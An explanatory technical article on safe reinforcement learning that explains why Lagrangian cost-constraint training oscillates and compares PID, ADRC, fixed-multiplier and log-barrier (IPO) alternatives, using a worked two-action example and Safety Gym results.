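# Barrier, exact-penalty, augmented-Lagrangian and action-projection alternatives to plain Lagrangian safe reinforcement learning

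## Constrained reinforcement learning and why the plain Lagrangian method oscillates

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm uses this number to make rewarding actions more likely. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the environment gives whenever the agent does something hazardous. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the total cost under a set limit.

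The usual way to enforce a cost limit is to penalize the agent for cost and adjust the penalty weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, during training. This plain Lagrangian method takes a few lines of code and is hard to beat, but it tends to oscillate. When cost exceeds the limit, the multiplier rises and cost drops well below the limit. The multiplier then falls, and cost climbs again. These oscillations are a nuisance in a simulator, but on a real robot they mean repeated periods of unsafe behavior.

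### The constrained problem

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with parameters θ computes those probabilities. The return J(π) is the average total reward the policy earns, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, a little below 1, for every step of delay. The advantage of an action is the gain in return from taking it now instead of drawing one from the policy. Cost likewise has an expected total J_C(π) and an advantage for each action.

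Constrained reinforcement learning keeps cost separate from reward because it is hard to choose in advance a penalty that gives the desired level of safety. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a test suite of the same name, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. The designer can instead fix the acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm find the fine that achieves it. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, adds that nobody can work out the right fine from the desired safety level before training. Too small a fine gives unsafe behavior, and too large a fine can stop the agent from learning anything.

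The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, and one or more cost functions with a limit on each. With one cost and a limit d, the problem reads:

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A policy that meets the limit is feasible, and one with cost below the limit is strictly feasible. The limit applies to the average cost. Ray and colleagues set d = 25 in episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for every unsafe step. A feasible policy could therefore touch things it should avoid on an average of one step in forty, and a single episode could have many more unsafe steps. Some stricter constraints cap the probability of a bad episode or set a separate limit for every state, but most of the work on oscillation uses the average.

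Somebody still has to write the cost function, and a wrong cost function yields an unsafe agent just as a wrong reward does. Ray and colleagues concede that the cost function needs specifying, but argue that designers can learn costs from human data as they learn rewards, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" should carry over between tasks more easily than a reward for assembling widgets.

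Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, require the constraint to hold at every iteration of training, not only for the final policy. Oscillation matters under this requirement because a method that ends with a good policy can still fail by violating the constraint earlier in training.

### PPO, the Lagrangian and the two updates

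Most of the methods that compete here build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced to stop a policy from changing too much on the strength of one batch of data. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the estimated advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

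min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

with ε typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy took some action half the time, and the action turned out well. The objective improves as its probability rises to 0.6, and then stops improving. If the action turned out badly, the gain stops at 0.4. The minimum keeps the estimate pessimistic: clipping discards a change that would flatter the objective, while a change that hurts it counts in full. On seven simulated robot tasks the version with ε = 0.2 reached an average normalized score of 0.82, against −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. None of this makes PPO safe. Clipping limits the incentive to move and leaves the ratio itself free, which is why the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes it as neither a hard bound on the update nor a safety guarantee.

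To bring in the cost limit, the plain Lagrangian method folds the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, the price of cost:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

The policy maximizes L and the multiplier minimizes it. If cost exceeds the limit, a larger λ makes L as low as one likes, so the only policies that survive this contest are feasible ones. Training approximates the contest with two gradient steps in turn:

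θ ← θ + η·∇[J(π) − λ·J_C(π)]

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(J_C(π) − d))

Here η and α are the step sizes for the policy and the multiplier λ. The multiplier rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, and the maximum keeps λ from going negative.

PPO-Lagrangian is this scheme with PPO as the policy step. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a form that replaces A with the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage and updates the multiplier once after each PPO update. Ray and colleagues made PPO-Lagrangian a standard baseline in 2019. Averaged over their 18 constrained environments, its constraint violation at the end of training was 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's, but its return was only 24% as high. Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate method that solves a small constrained problem at each update, kept 78%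 of the return but also 59% of the violation. In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) still treat PPO-Lagrangian as a strong baseline and report that their own method performs comparably.

These averages can hide large oscillations. One of the benchmark's measures is the cost rate, the average cost over the whole of training. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with violent oscillations can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

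### Strong duality: why a price could be enough

The Lagrangian method replaces a constraint with a penalty weighted by a multiplier. In a general optimization problem, the optimal value of the resulting dual problem may differ from the optimal value under the constraint, and the difference is called the duality gap. Problems with a concave objective and a convex constraint usually have no gap. At first sight, this result does not cover reinforcement learning, because the return is not a concave function of the policy.

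Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is still zero. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is the largest value of L over all policies. Every feasible policy has J_C − d ≤ 0, so its L is at least its reward, and D(λ) is therefore at least the best feasible reward. Strong duality means that D(λ*) equals the best feasible reward for some multiplier λ*. The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one strictly feasible policy (Slater's condition).

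The proof describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted, rather than by its action probabilities. Return and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies, because each is a sum of frequency times reward or frequency times cost. The set of achievable frequencies is also convex, meaning that any weighted average of two policies' frequencies can be achieved by a single policy. So between the best policy under a tight cost limit and the best policy under a loose one, there is a policy whose return and cost both lie any chosen fraction of the way between theirs. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the limit, which implies a zero duality gap by a classical theorem.

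The result applies to the set of all policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Averaging the weights of two networks does not average their visit frequencies, so the central step of the argument fails. Paternain and colleagues recover an approximate version. If the network can come within ε of any policy in every state, the duality gap is at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ), where the constant grows with the size of the multiplier. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 100. They also acknowledge that the assumption often fails in practice, because networks usually output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Strong duality can also fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs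 a small example in which this uncertainty produces a positive gap, which disappears when the uncertainty is removed.

For ordinary constrained problems, therefore, a correct Lagrange multiplier exists, at least approximately. This doesn't guarantee that training will find it, or that the policy will behave well once training does. A very small problem is enough to show this.

### A two-action example

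Consider a problem with one state and two actions. The risky action has reward 2 and cost 1, and the safe action has zero reward and zero cost. The policy chooses the risky action with probability p, and its expected cost must not exceed d = 0.2. The expected reward is 2p and the expected cost is p, so the optimum is p = 0.2, with expected reward 0.4.

The Lagrangian is 2p − λ(p − 0.2). When λ < 2, the best response is p = 1, and D(λ) = 2 − 0.8λ. When λ > 2, the best response is p = 0, and D(λ) = 0.2λ. The two lines meet at λ = 2, where D equals 0.4, the constrained optimum. So strong duality holds and λ* = 2. This multiplier is also the rate at which the best reward increases as the limit is loosened, so loosening the limit by 0.1 would add 0.2 to the best reward.

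At λ = 2, the multiplier that solves the dual problem, the Lagrangian equals 0.4 for every p from 0 to 1. Optimizing it therefore does not favor p = 0.2 over p = 1, which is five times the limit. No other fixed multiplier leads to p = 0.2 either.

Training the policy to convergence at each value of λ does not stop the oscillation. Paternain and colleagues analyze this approach as dual descent, in which a reinforcement learning algorithm maximizes L before each step on λ. In the example, λ rises by 0.8α whenever it is below 2, because p jumps to 1, and falls by 0.2α whenever it is above 2, because p drops to 0. The run eventually alternates between one fully risky policy and four fully safe ones. The risky action has probability 0.2 on average, as it should, but no policy in the sequence is close to the optimum. This is consistent with their convergence theorem, which bounds the value of D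 but guarantees nothing about any individual policy.

The plain Lagrangian method takes small steps on both sides instead. In the limit of very small and equal steps, the example follows

dp/dt = 2 − λ

dλ/dt = p − 0.2

Each quantity moves at a rate that depends only on the other's distance from its optimum. The solutions are circles around the point p = 0.2, λ = 2, because (p − 0.2)² + (λ − 2)² never changes. If p starts at 0.25 and λ at 2, the cost is over the limit, so λ rises and p begins to fall. When p gets back to 0.2, λ has reached its maximum of 2.05, so p keeps falling. By the time λ is back at 2, p is down to 0.15. The cost is now under the limit, so λ falls below 2 and p rises back to 0.25. This cycle repeats indefinitely, and the policy exceeds the limit for half of it.

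Actual training takes discrete steps, and these make things worse. With both step sizes at 0.1 and both updates made from the same old values, the squared distance from the optimum grows by a factor of 1.01 at every step. A full cycle takes about 63 steps, over which the distance grows by about 37%:

| Step | p (expected cost) | Reward | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 2.000 |
| 16 | 0.199 | 0.40 | 2.054 |
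| 32 | 0.141 | 0.28 | 1.997 |
| 47 | 0.198 | 0.40 | 1.937 |
| 63 | 0.268 | 0.54 | 2.000 |

In the fifth cycle p reaches 0, and since a probability cannot go lower, clipping stops the swings from growing. After that, p cycles permanently between 0 and about 0.43, more than twice the limit. If the λ step instead uses the newly updated policy, the swings continue at a constant size rather than growing.

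The method oscillates because λ lags behind cost. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it keeps rising while cost is above the limit and peaks only when cost has come back down to the limit. In the circle, λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after cost. Stooke and colleagues show the same lag in a real training run, where a simulated four-legged robot had to press buttons under a cost limit of 200, and cost and multiplier oscillated throughout. Control engineers see the same pattern in badly tuned integral controllers, which respond only to accumulated error.

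### How far the example carries over

A circle that never shrinks is a special case. Stooke and colleagues draw on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr that eliminates the multiplier and leaves the equation of an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. The curvature of the Lagrangian, meaning how sharply it bends as the policy parameters change, acts as friction, and enough of it makes the oscillations die out. The example has no curvature because its reward and cost are both linear in p. Making p a sigmoid function of a single network weight changes the circle into another closed loop but adds no friction. Most real problems have some curvature, so whether the oscillations die out in practice depends on how much there is relative to the step sizes.

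Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, works out the answer for a linearized problem with one constraint. Let a be the curvature of the objective near the optimum and c the rate at which cost changes with the policy parameter. The pair oscillates exactly when

α/η > a²/(4c²)

In the example a = 0, so every choice of step sizes oscillates. If a and c both equal 1, the multiplier's step has to be less than a quarter of the policy's to avoid oscillation. Baelde checked the default settings in three widely used codebases. OpenAI's original code has a policy step of 0.0003 and a multiplier step of 0.05, so the multiplier's step is 167 times the policy's. In the two libraries from the PKU-Alignment group, it is 117 times the policy's. These ratios are upper bounds, and nobody measures a and c for a large network before training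 it, so they do not prove that a given run will oscillate. But common practice is the opposite of what the convergence theory assumes, which is a multiplier that changes much more slowly than the policy.

Practitioners have a reason for ignoring the theory. As Stooke and colleagues point out, a slow multiplier lets the policy violate the constraint for a long time before the multiplier grows large enough to correct it. The plain method therefore offers a choice between long violations and repeated ones, and for a safety method the long ones may be worse. Recent work has not removed the difficulty. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists slow progress and sensitivity to the ratio of the two step sizes as weaknesses of the standard approach, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls instability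 a broadly recognized problem even with a single multiplier.

In the circle example, p averages 0.2 over the run, and many convergence proofs rely on this kind of averaging. They cover a mixture that picks one of the run's policies at random each time. Lu and colleagues object that storing every policy takes a lot of memory and that a randomly drawn policy may violate the limit badly. People therefore deploy the last iterate, the final policy that training produces, but the mixture guarantee does not hold for it. In the example, the last iterate's quality depends on where in the cycle training stopped.

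### The test suites and the questions

Most of the experiments use two collections of simulated tasks. Safety Gym, from 2019, has three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged walker) that navigate to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazard zones, fragile vases and moving obstacles. The layout changes every episode. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds Safety Gym on a current physics engine and adds more robots and tasks, including running under a speed limit and circling inside a boundary. It also provides a library of 16 algorithms.

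Five families of methods are designed to improve on the plain Lagrangian. PID control keeps the multiplier but sets it using the current cost and its trend as well as the accumulated violation. A log barrier adds a term to the objective that falls without bound as cost nears the limit. An exact penalty is zero below the limit and proportional to the excess above it. An augmented Lagrangian combines the multiplier with a penalty on the squared violation. A safety layer replaces each action the policy selects with the nearest action that a model predicts to be safe.

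Four questions separate them, and the two-action example gives each a concrete form:

1. Does the oscillation stop, so that p settles instead of circling?
2. What does the method lose in reward? A policy that settles at p = 0.15 is steady and safe, but it earns 0.3 where 0.4 was available.
3. Can training start from an unsafe policy? An untrained agent that picks between the two actions at random has p = 0.5, two and a half times the limit.
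4. How much tuning remains once a barrier strength, a penalty factor or a set of controller gains joins or replaces the multiplier's step size?

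## The case for keeping the multiplier and controlling it better

A control engineer would see a multiplier that oscillates around its correct value as a badly designed controller, not a reason to give up on multipliers. The plain update is an integral controller, and control theory offers standard ways to reduce its oscillation. These change only the update rule for λ and leave the policy step and the Lagrangian as they were.

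### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues borrowed the PID controller, one of the most widely used tools in control engineering. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. After each batch of experience, their method measures the cost J_C and computes

Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D, called gains, set the strength of each term. When K_P and K_D are zero, the method reduces to plain Lagrangian safe reinforcement learning, with K_I as the multiplier's step size.

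Only the integral term, which accumulates past constraint violations, can hold λ at the right value once cost is exactly at the limit. In the two-action example, λ must equal 2 at the optimum. A purely proportional controller with a gain of 10 produces λ = 2 only when p = 0.4, so it would settle at twice the limit.

The proportional term responds to the current violation. When cost is above the limit but falling, this term falls too, so λ can start to fall before cost reaches the limit. The derivative term responds to increases in cost even below the limit, so it acts before a violation happens. Because of the maximum in its definition, this term raises λ when cost rises but does not lower λ when cost falls.

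Letting λ change faster requires adjustments elsewhere in the algorithm. Stooke and colleagues divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ, because a large λ would otherwise cause a very large policy step. They also estimate future reward and future cost separately, because a combined estimate would go out of date whenever λ jumped.

### Why a proportional term stops the circling

In the two-action example, write x = p − 0.2 for the distance from the optimum. The policy still follows dx/dt = 2 − λ. Adding a proportional gain K to the integral term changes the multiplier's equation to

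dλ/dt = x + K·dx/dt

Differentiating the policy's equation and substituting for dλ/dt gives

d²x/dt² + K·dx/dt + x = 0

This is the spring equation again, with K supplying the friction that the example lacked. Trying a solution of the form e^(st) turns it into

s² + K·s + 1 = 0

with roots s = (−K ± √(K² − 4))/2. At K = 0 the roots are purely imaginary, which gives the endless circles of the plain method. Any positive K gives both roots a negative real part, so the circles become inward spirals. With K = 0.5, each swing is about a fifth the size of the one before it. At K = 2 the two roots merge at −1. Engineers call this critical damping, and it is the fastest return to the optimum without oscillation. A run that starts at p = 0.25 and λ = 2 then follows x = 0.05·(1 + t)·e^(−t), which brings p to 0.202 by time 5 and never takes it below 0.2. Still larger gains don't bring back the oscillation,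 but they slow the approach: at K = 10 it takes roughly ten times as long.

Discrete steps narrow the range of gains that work. With the earlier step size of 0.1, K must exceed 0.1 to cancel the growth that discrete steps cause, and above about 20 the proportional term itself overshoots. The largest workable gain is still about 200 times the smallest.

Stooke and colleagues derive the same effect for any number of policy parameters. The proportional term adds friction, and never removes it, along the direction in which cost changes. A quadratic penalty has a similar effect, and *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) treats the two as one method. In the example, the derivative term instead acts like extra mass on the spring. Cost climbs more slowly, so a run that starts with too low a multiplier overshoots less, but the oscillations never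 shrink.

### The Safety Gym experiments of 2020

Stooke and colleagues tested their controller on four Safety Gym tasks covering all three of the suite's robots. They varied K_I over several powers of ten, with K_P at 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs per setting. They scored safety by summing the cost above the limit over training, so periods below the limit could not offset violations.

On the hardest goal task, proportional control reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise once K_I exceeded 0.0001, and returns stayed high while K_I was below 0.1. On all four tasks, it reduced the total excess cost for K_I below 0.1. It achieved a combination of high reward and low violation that the plain method did not reach at any K_I tested, and that beat the results Ray and colleagues had published a year earlier. The paper gives these results almost entirely as curves, which show the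 damping clearly but don't provide a single figure for the improvement.

The plain method could also remove the swings in cost if K_I was large enough, but it then earned less reward. The two-action example shows why. If the multiplier's step is α times the policy's, α·(p − 0.2)² + (λ − 2)² stays constant, so a faster multiplier shifts the oscillation from the cost to λ. In the experiment with K_I = 0.1, λ jumped between extremes, and the agent alternated between learning to increase reward and learning to avoid cost. Proportional control with K_I = 0.001 kept λ fairly steady and let the agent learn from reward at every iteration.

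The derivative term was tested by raising the cost limit partway through training. On the point robot's task, the limit went from 10 to 35. With derivative control, the cost rose gradually to the new limit and overshot it less.

They also addressed the gains' dependence on reward scale. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes λ* ten times larger, so all the gains have to grow with it. Rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient removes this dependence. Learning curves were then nearly identical when rewards were ten times larger or smaller.

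Proportional control also works outside reinforcement learning. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) studies a version that adds a moving average to the proportional term, and shows that raising the proportional gain steadily increases the damping. The paper compares this controller with popular optimizers, each tuned by grid search, on a support vector machine, a classical method for sorting data into two classes. Only the proportional-integral controller reached the correct multipliers. Momentum, the usual way to speed up gradient steps, did not stop the oscillation and could make it worse.

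### ADRC: estimating the disturbance

An integral term overcorrects when training starts from a very unsafe policy. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) limits the probability of unsafe behavior. From unsafe starting policies, the accumulated sum grew so quickly that the policy soon became 100% safe, which is more cautious than such a constraint requires. The paper fixes this by restraining the integral term while the violation is large.

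*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the controller's target instead. Its active disturbance rejection controller (ADRC) tracks a reference cost r, which starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to the limit d without overshooting. The agent is therefore allowed some violation early in training, and this allowance shrinks as r approaches d.

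The rest of the method concerns whatever pushes cost off that schedule. Zhang and colleagues model the acceleration of cost as the multiplier's influence plus an unknown disturbance, which covers changes in the policy, sampling noise and anything else the model omits. A small running calculation, the observer, infers the disturbance from how cost has actually moved. The update then cancels the estimate. With e = J_C − r, the rule works out as

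λ = (k₁ + ω·k₂)·e + ω·k₁·∫e dt + (k₂ + ω)·de/dt − d²r/dt²

where k₁ and k₂ are gains and ω is the speed of the observer. Apart from the last term, this is a PID rule with a moving target and linked gains. If r is fixed at d, suitable constants turn it into the PID update, and others turn it into the plain one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both are special cases "in form", and the qualification matters. To make the proportional and derivative terms vanish, k₂ has to equal −ω, whereas the method requires k₂ to be positive. So the plain update fits the formula but isn't a setting anyone could choose within the method.

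The system is stable only if the observer is fast enough. Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on ω and estimate it during training from recent changes in cost. They say this removes the trial and error of PID tuning. Their stability proof covers the simplified model of cost, not the neural network being trained.

They ran three robots (a car, a faster race car and a four-legged "ant") on four tasks each, with a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. Each update rule was combined with PPO, with its predecessor TRPO, and with DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that reuse stored experience. The headline result is a reduction of up to 74% in the share of training episodes over the limit, up to 89% in the size of violations and up to 67% in average cost. With PPO, four of the tasks came out as follows:

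| Task | Episodes over the limit: plain | PID | ADRC | Average cost: plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% | 84.1 | 69.0 | 34.2 |
| CarCircle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 33.5 | 31.2 | 18.9 |
| RacecarGoal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% | 54.2 | 49.0 | 30.1 |
| RacecarPush | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% | 35.5 | 49.7 | 29.4 |

ADRC is the safest of the three rules in every row, but its average cost over training is still above 25 on three of the four tasks. A policy whose average cost equals the limit could exceed it in about half its episodes, so a low percentage of episodes over the limit partly reflects an average cost well below it. The results also depend on the base algorithm. With DDPG on CarButton, all three rules exceeded the limit in more than 98% of episodes.

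On Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, the extra safety reduced reward during training. Combined with TRPO, ADRC cut the share of violating episodes from 39% under PID to 1%, but average reward fell from 1,448 to 1,081. ADRC's final policies, however, earned more reward than PID's (1,384 against 1,038) with lower constraint cost. Zhang and colleagues also ran one final policy from each method on the CarCircle track for 5,000 steps. The plain method's policy took 496 unsafe steps, PID's took 320 and ADRC's took 132. The limit of 25 per 1,000 steps allows 125, so ADRC's policy was slightly over it and the other two were far over.

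ADRC still has constants to choose. Zhang and colleagues have automated the choice of ω, but a poor k₁ can make ADRC worse than the plain Lagrangian method. Raising k₁ from 0.1 to 1 increased the share of violating episodes from 33% to 70% on RacecarGoal, and from 16% to 86% on CarPush, where the plain method's share was 46%.

### Fixed multipliers against automatic ones

All these rules try to find a good multiplier during training. To see how well they do, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first measured what fixed multipliers achieve. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, of which four were navigation tasks with the point robot and four had a speed limit. On each task they trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds per value and 35 million steps per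 run, and recorded return and cost over the last 5% of training.

Return and cost both fell as λ rose, apart from small reversals on two tasks, but the shape of the trade-off varied widely. On the circle task, reward rose sharply with cost up to a cost of about 20 and very little after that. On Hopper, the trade-off was steep below 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. On the button task, it was close to a straight line. As in the two-action example, every point on a straight line is equally good at one particular multiplier.

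The best fixed multiplier depended on both the task and the limit. For a limit of 25, it was 0.73 on the push task and 4.33 on the button task, and tightening the limit to 10 raised these to 2.24 and 7.95. Even the chosen multiplier did not always bring the cost close to the limit. On the circle task with a limit of 25, it gave an average cost of only 4.75.

Spoor and colleagues then compared the chosen fixed multiplier with the plain update and with PID, at two cost limits per task. The plain update's final average cost was within the limit in 12 of these 16 cases, compared with 9 each for PID and the fixed multiplier. Among the methods that met the limit, the plain update had the highest return in 7 cases, PID in 6 and the fixed multiplier in 2. No method met the limit in the remaining case. The ranking changed with the limit even within a task. On the four navigation tasks, the plain update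 did best in three at a limit of 10, while PID did best in three at a limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is best overall and that a comparison at one cost limit can mislead. Results also varied so much between seeds that a method could meet the limit on average while individual runs exceeded it.

PID's worst result came on the goal task with a limit of 10, where its final cost was 27.5 and the plain update's was 9.1. The settings probably account for much of this. Spoor and colleagues tried one set of gains, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at zero, which they describe as the most common configuration in practice. At an excess cost of 17, the proportional term adds less than 0.002 to λ, so it provides almost no damping. The integral term is also slow. If λ starts at 1 and updates once per batch of 20,000 steps, an excess of 17 takes it to about 4 by the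 end of training, short of the 4.67 they had picked as the best fixed value. The plain update had a step size of 0.035, 350 times the integral gain. This is a fair test of settings that people use, but it is weak evidence about proportional control because the proportional gain was so small.

### Is PID worth the extra gains?

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* argues that PID adds hyperparameters, lacks theoretical guarantees and often fails to beat the plain update. The objection about guarantees is the weakest of the three, because the damping result holds for the simplified dynamics, and the plain method's convergence proofs assume a multiplier that updates slowly, which hardly anyone uses.

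The complaint about performance is better supported. The PID baseline in the ADRC experiments had a proportional gain of 0.1, large enough to matter, and with PPO it still produced more violating episodes than the plain update on two of the four tasks in the table. The differences are smaller than the spread between seeds, so they show neither harm nor a reliable benefit from PID. *Saute RL* (2022) compared PID with the plain update on top of TRPO and found no significant difference even after considerable tuning. On a task where a car drives to goals, both earned the same average reward. Average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and at least 64 without.

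Tuning is the hardest complaint to answer, because the 2020 paper presented robustness as one of PID's main attractions. When Zhang and colleagues varied only the derivative gain on CarPush, the share of violating episodes ranged from 51% to nearly 100%. The worst result came at a gain of 0.001, which almost removes the derivative term, and they report no spread across seeds, so an unlucky run may partly explain it. More damaging evidence comes from problems with several cost limits, where each limit has its own multiplier and all of them act on one policy. *LOCU* (2026) tried gains similar to those in the 2020 paper on such a problem, and only a narrow range, around K_I = 0.001, kept costs fairly steady near their limits. The wide range of workable gains that Stooke and colleagues found with one constraint may not hold when a second is added.

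## The case for log barriers

Better control of the multiplier λ makes its swings smaller, but the policy can still cross the limit. If λ starts too low, only violations can raise it to the right value and hold it there. Advocates of log barriers think a safe learner should always stay within the limit, so their policy starts below it and approaches it only from that side. The idea comes from interior-point methods, which are standard optimization algorithms that reach a constrained optimum through the inside of the feasible region.

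### IPO: a barrier inside PPO's objective

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, brought this idea to deep reinforcement learning as Interior-point Policy Optimization. They begin with an ideal penalty that is zero for every feasible policy and minus infinity for every other. Gradient methods can't use it, because it is flat inside the limit and gives no warning of the edge. A logarithm does give a warning. Let s be the slack, meaning the limit d minus the expected cost J_C. IPO maximizes

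L_CLIP + (1/t)·log(s)

where L_CLIP is PPO's clipped objective. A problem with several limits gets one logarithm for each.

At t = 20, the logarithmic term lowers the objective by only 0.35 as the slack shrinks from 1 to 0.001. Its slope, which grows a thousandfold over the same range, holds the policy back from the constraint boundary.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record rewards and costs.
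2. Estimate the advantages and the average cost, which gives the slack.
3. Take a gradient step on the objective above.

No step updates a multiplier, but the barrier implies one. Its gradient is −∇J_C/(t·s), so the policy moves exactly as it would under a Lagrangian with

λ = 1/(t·s)

IPO computes its effective multiplier from the current cost instead of learning it, so the multiplier doubles as soon as the slack halves. Unlike the plain Lagrangian method, IPO has no running sum that could lag behind the cost.

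The purely proportional controller also had no memory, and in the two-action example it settled at twice the limit. A barrier has the same kind of error, but it settles below the limit, so the constraint is still satisfied.

### What the barrier does in the two-action example

The barrier objective for the example is 2p + (1/t)·log(0.2 − p). Its derivative is zero when 2 = 1/(t·(0.2 − p)), so the optimum is

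p = 0.2 − 1/(2t)

With t = 20, the policy settles at p = 0.175 and earns 0.35 of the available 0.4. The implied multiplier is 1/(20 × 0.025) = 2, which equals λ*. The lost reward is 0.05, exactly 1/t. The loss would be 1/t for any λ* in a linear problem like this one, as long as the optimum lies between the extremes. The slack at the optimum is 1/(t·λ*) and each unit of slack reduces the reward by λ*, so λ* cancels.

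A larger t recovers most of the lost reward but increases the objective's curvature, which is 1/(t·s²), or 4t at the optimum. Some curvature helps, since the plain Lagrangian had none in this example and never converged. But gradient ascent moves away from the optimum when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so a large t requires small steps.

| t | p at the optimum | Reward | Curvature | Largest stable step |
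|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 80 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.195 | 0.39 | 400 | 0.005 |

The step size of 0.1 from the earlier examples is therefore too large at t = 20. From p = 0.17, one step moves the policy to p = 0.203, which is over the limit, where the logarithm is undefined.

Sampling noise is also a problem because training has to estimate the slack. At p = 0.175, the cost estimated from a batch of 1,000 actions has a standard error of 0.012, about half the true slack. An error of that size changes the computed weight on the cost from 2 to 3.9 or 1.4, depending on its direction. In about one batch in fifty, the estimated cost is at or above the limit even though the policy is safe.

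### The m/t bound and the hole in its proof

Liu and colleagues state a theorem that IPO's reward is at most m/t below the best feasible reward, where m is the number of constraints. With one constraint, the proof starts at the barrier optimum, where the gradient of the barrier objective is zero. Setting λ = 1/(t·s) makes the gradient of the Lagrangian zero too, and the proof concludes that the policy optimizes the Lagrangian at that λ. Since λ·s = 1/t, the dual value D(λ) equals the policy's reward plus 1/t. D(λ) is never below the best feasible reward, so the policy's reward is within 1/t of it.

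The step from a zero gradient to an optimum is valid if the Lagrangian is convex in the parameters (the paper minimizes the negative of the reward), but it generally isn't convex in neural-network weights. A zero gradient may then mark only a local optimum or a saddle point. Even in the two-action example, the gradient can be small when the policy is far from optimal. Let p be the sigmoid of a single network weight, and suppose training has reached p = 0.001. At t = 20 the gradient with respect to the weight is only 0.0017, so the policy barely changes. But the reward is 0.002 and the loss is nearly 0.4, about eight times 1/t.

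The bound does hold in a narrower setting, for the best barrier policy among all policies. Return and cost are linear in a policy's visit frequencies, so the barrier objective is concave in them. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same m/t gap for convex problems, but guarantee only an approximately stationary point for non-convex ones. IPO's theorem also compares values of PPO's clipped objective, which scores a new policy on data from the previous one, not values of the return. So m/t is a reasonable estimate of the return lost to the barrier if training finds the best barrier policy, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

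### IPO's own experiments

Liu and colleagues compared IPO with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and with primal-dual optimization (PDO), a plain Lagrangian method run on the same PPO objective. They averaged results over ten seeds on three simulated robot tasks. In Point-Gather, a point robot collects two apples placed among eight bombs and may hit at most 0.1 bombs per episode on average. In Point-Circle, the same robot runs around a circle without leaving a safe zone. In HalfCheetah-Safe, a two-legged robot runs under a speed limit.

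IPO earned more reward than CPO at lower constraint cost, though CPO converged faster. PDO found an equally good policy on Point-Gather, but its performance varied widely during training. It did worst on Point-Circle, and on HalfCheetah-Safe it met the limit but earned the lowest reward. The paper attributes the Point-Circle result to a bad starting multiplier and step size, so that comparison partly reflects how PDO was tuned.

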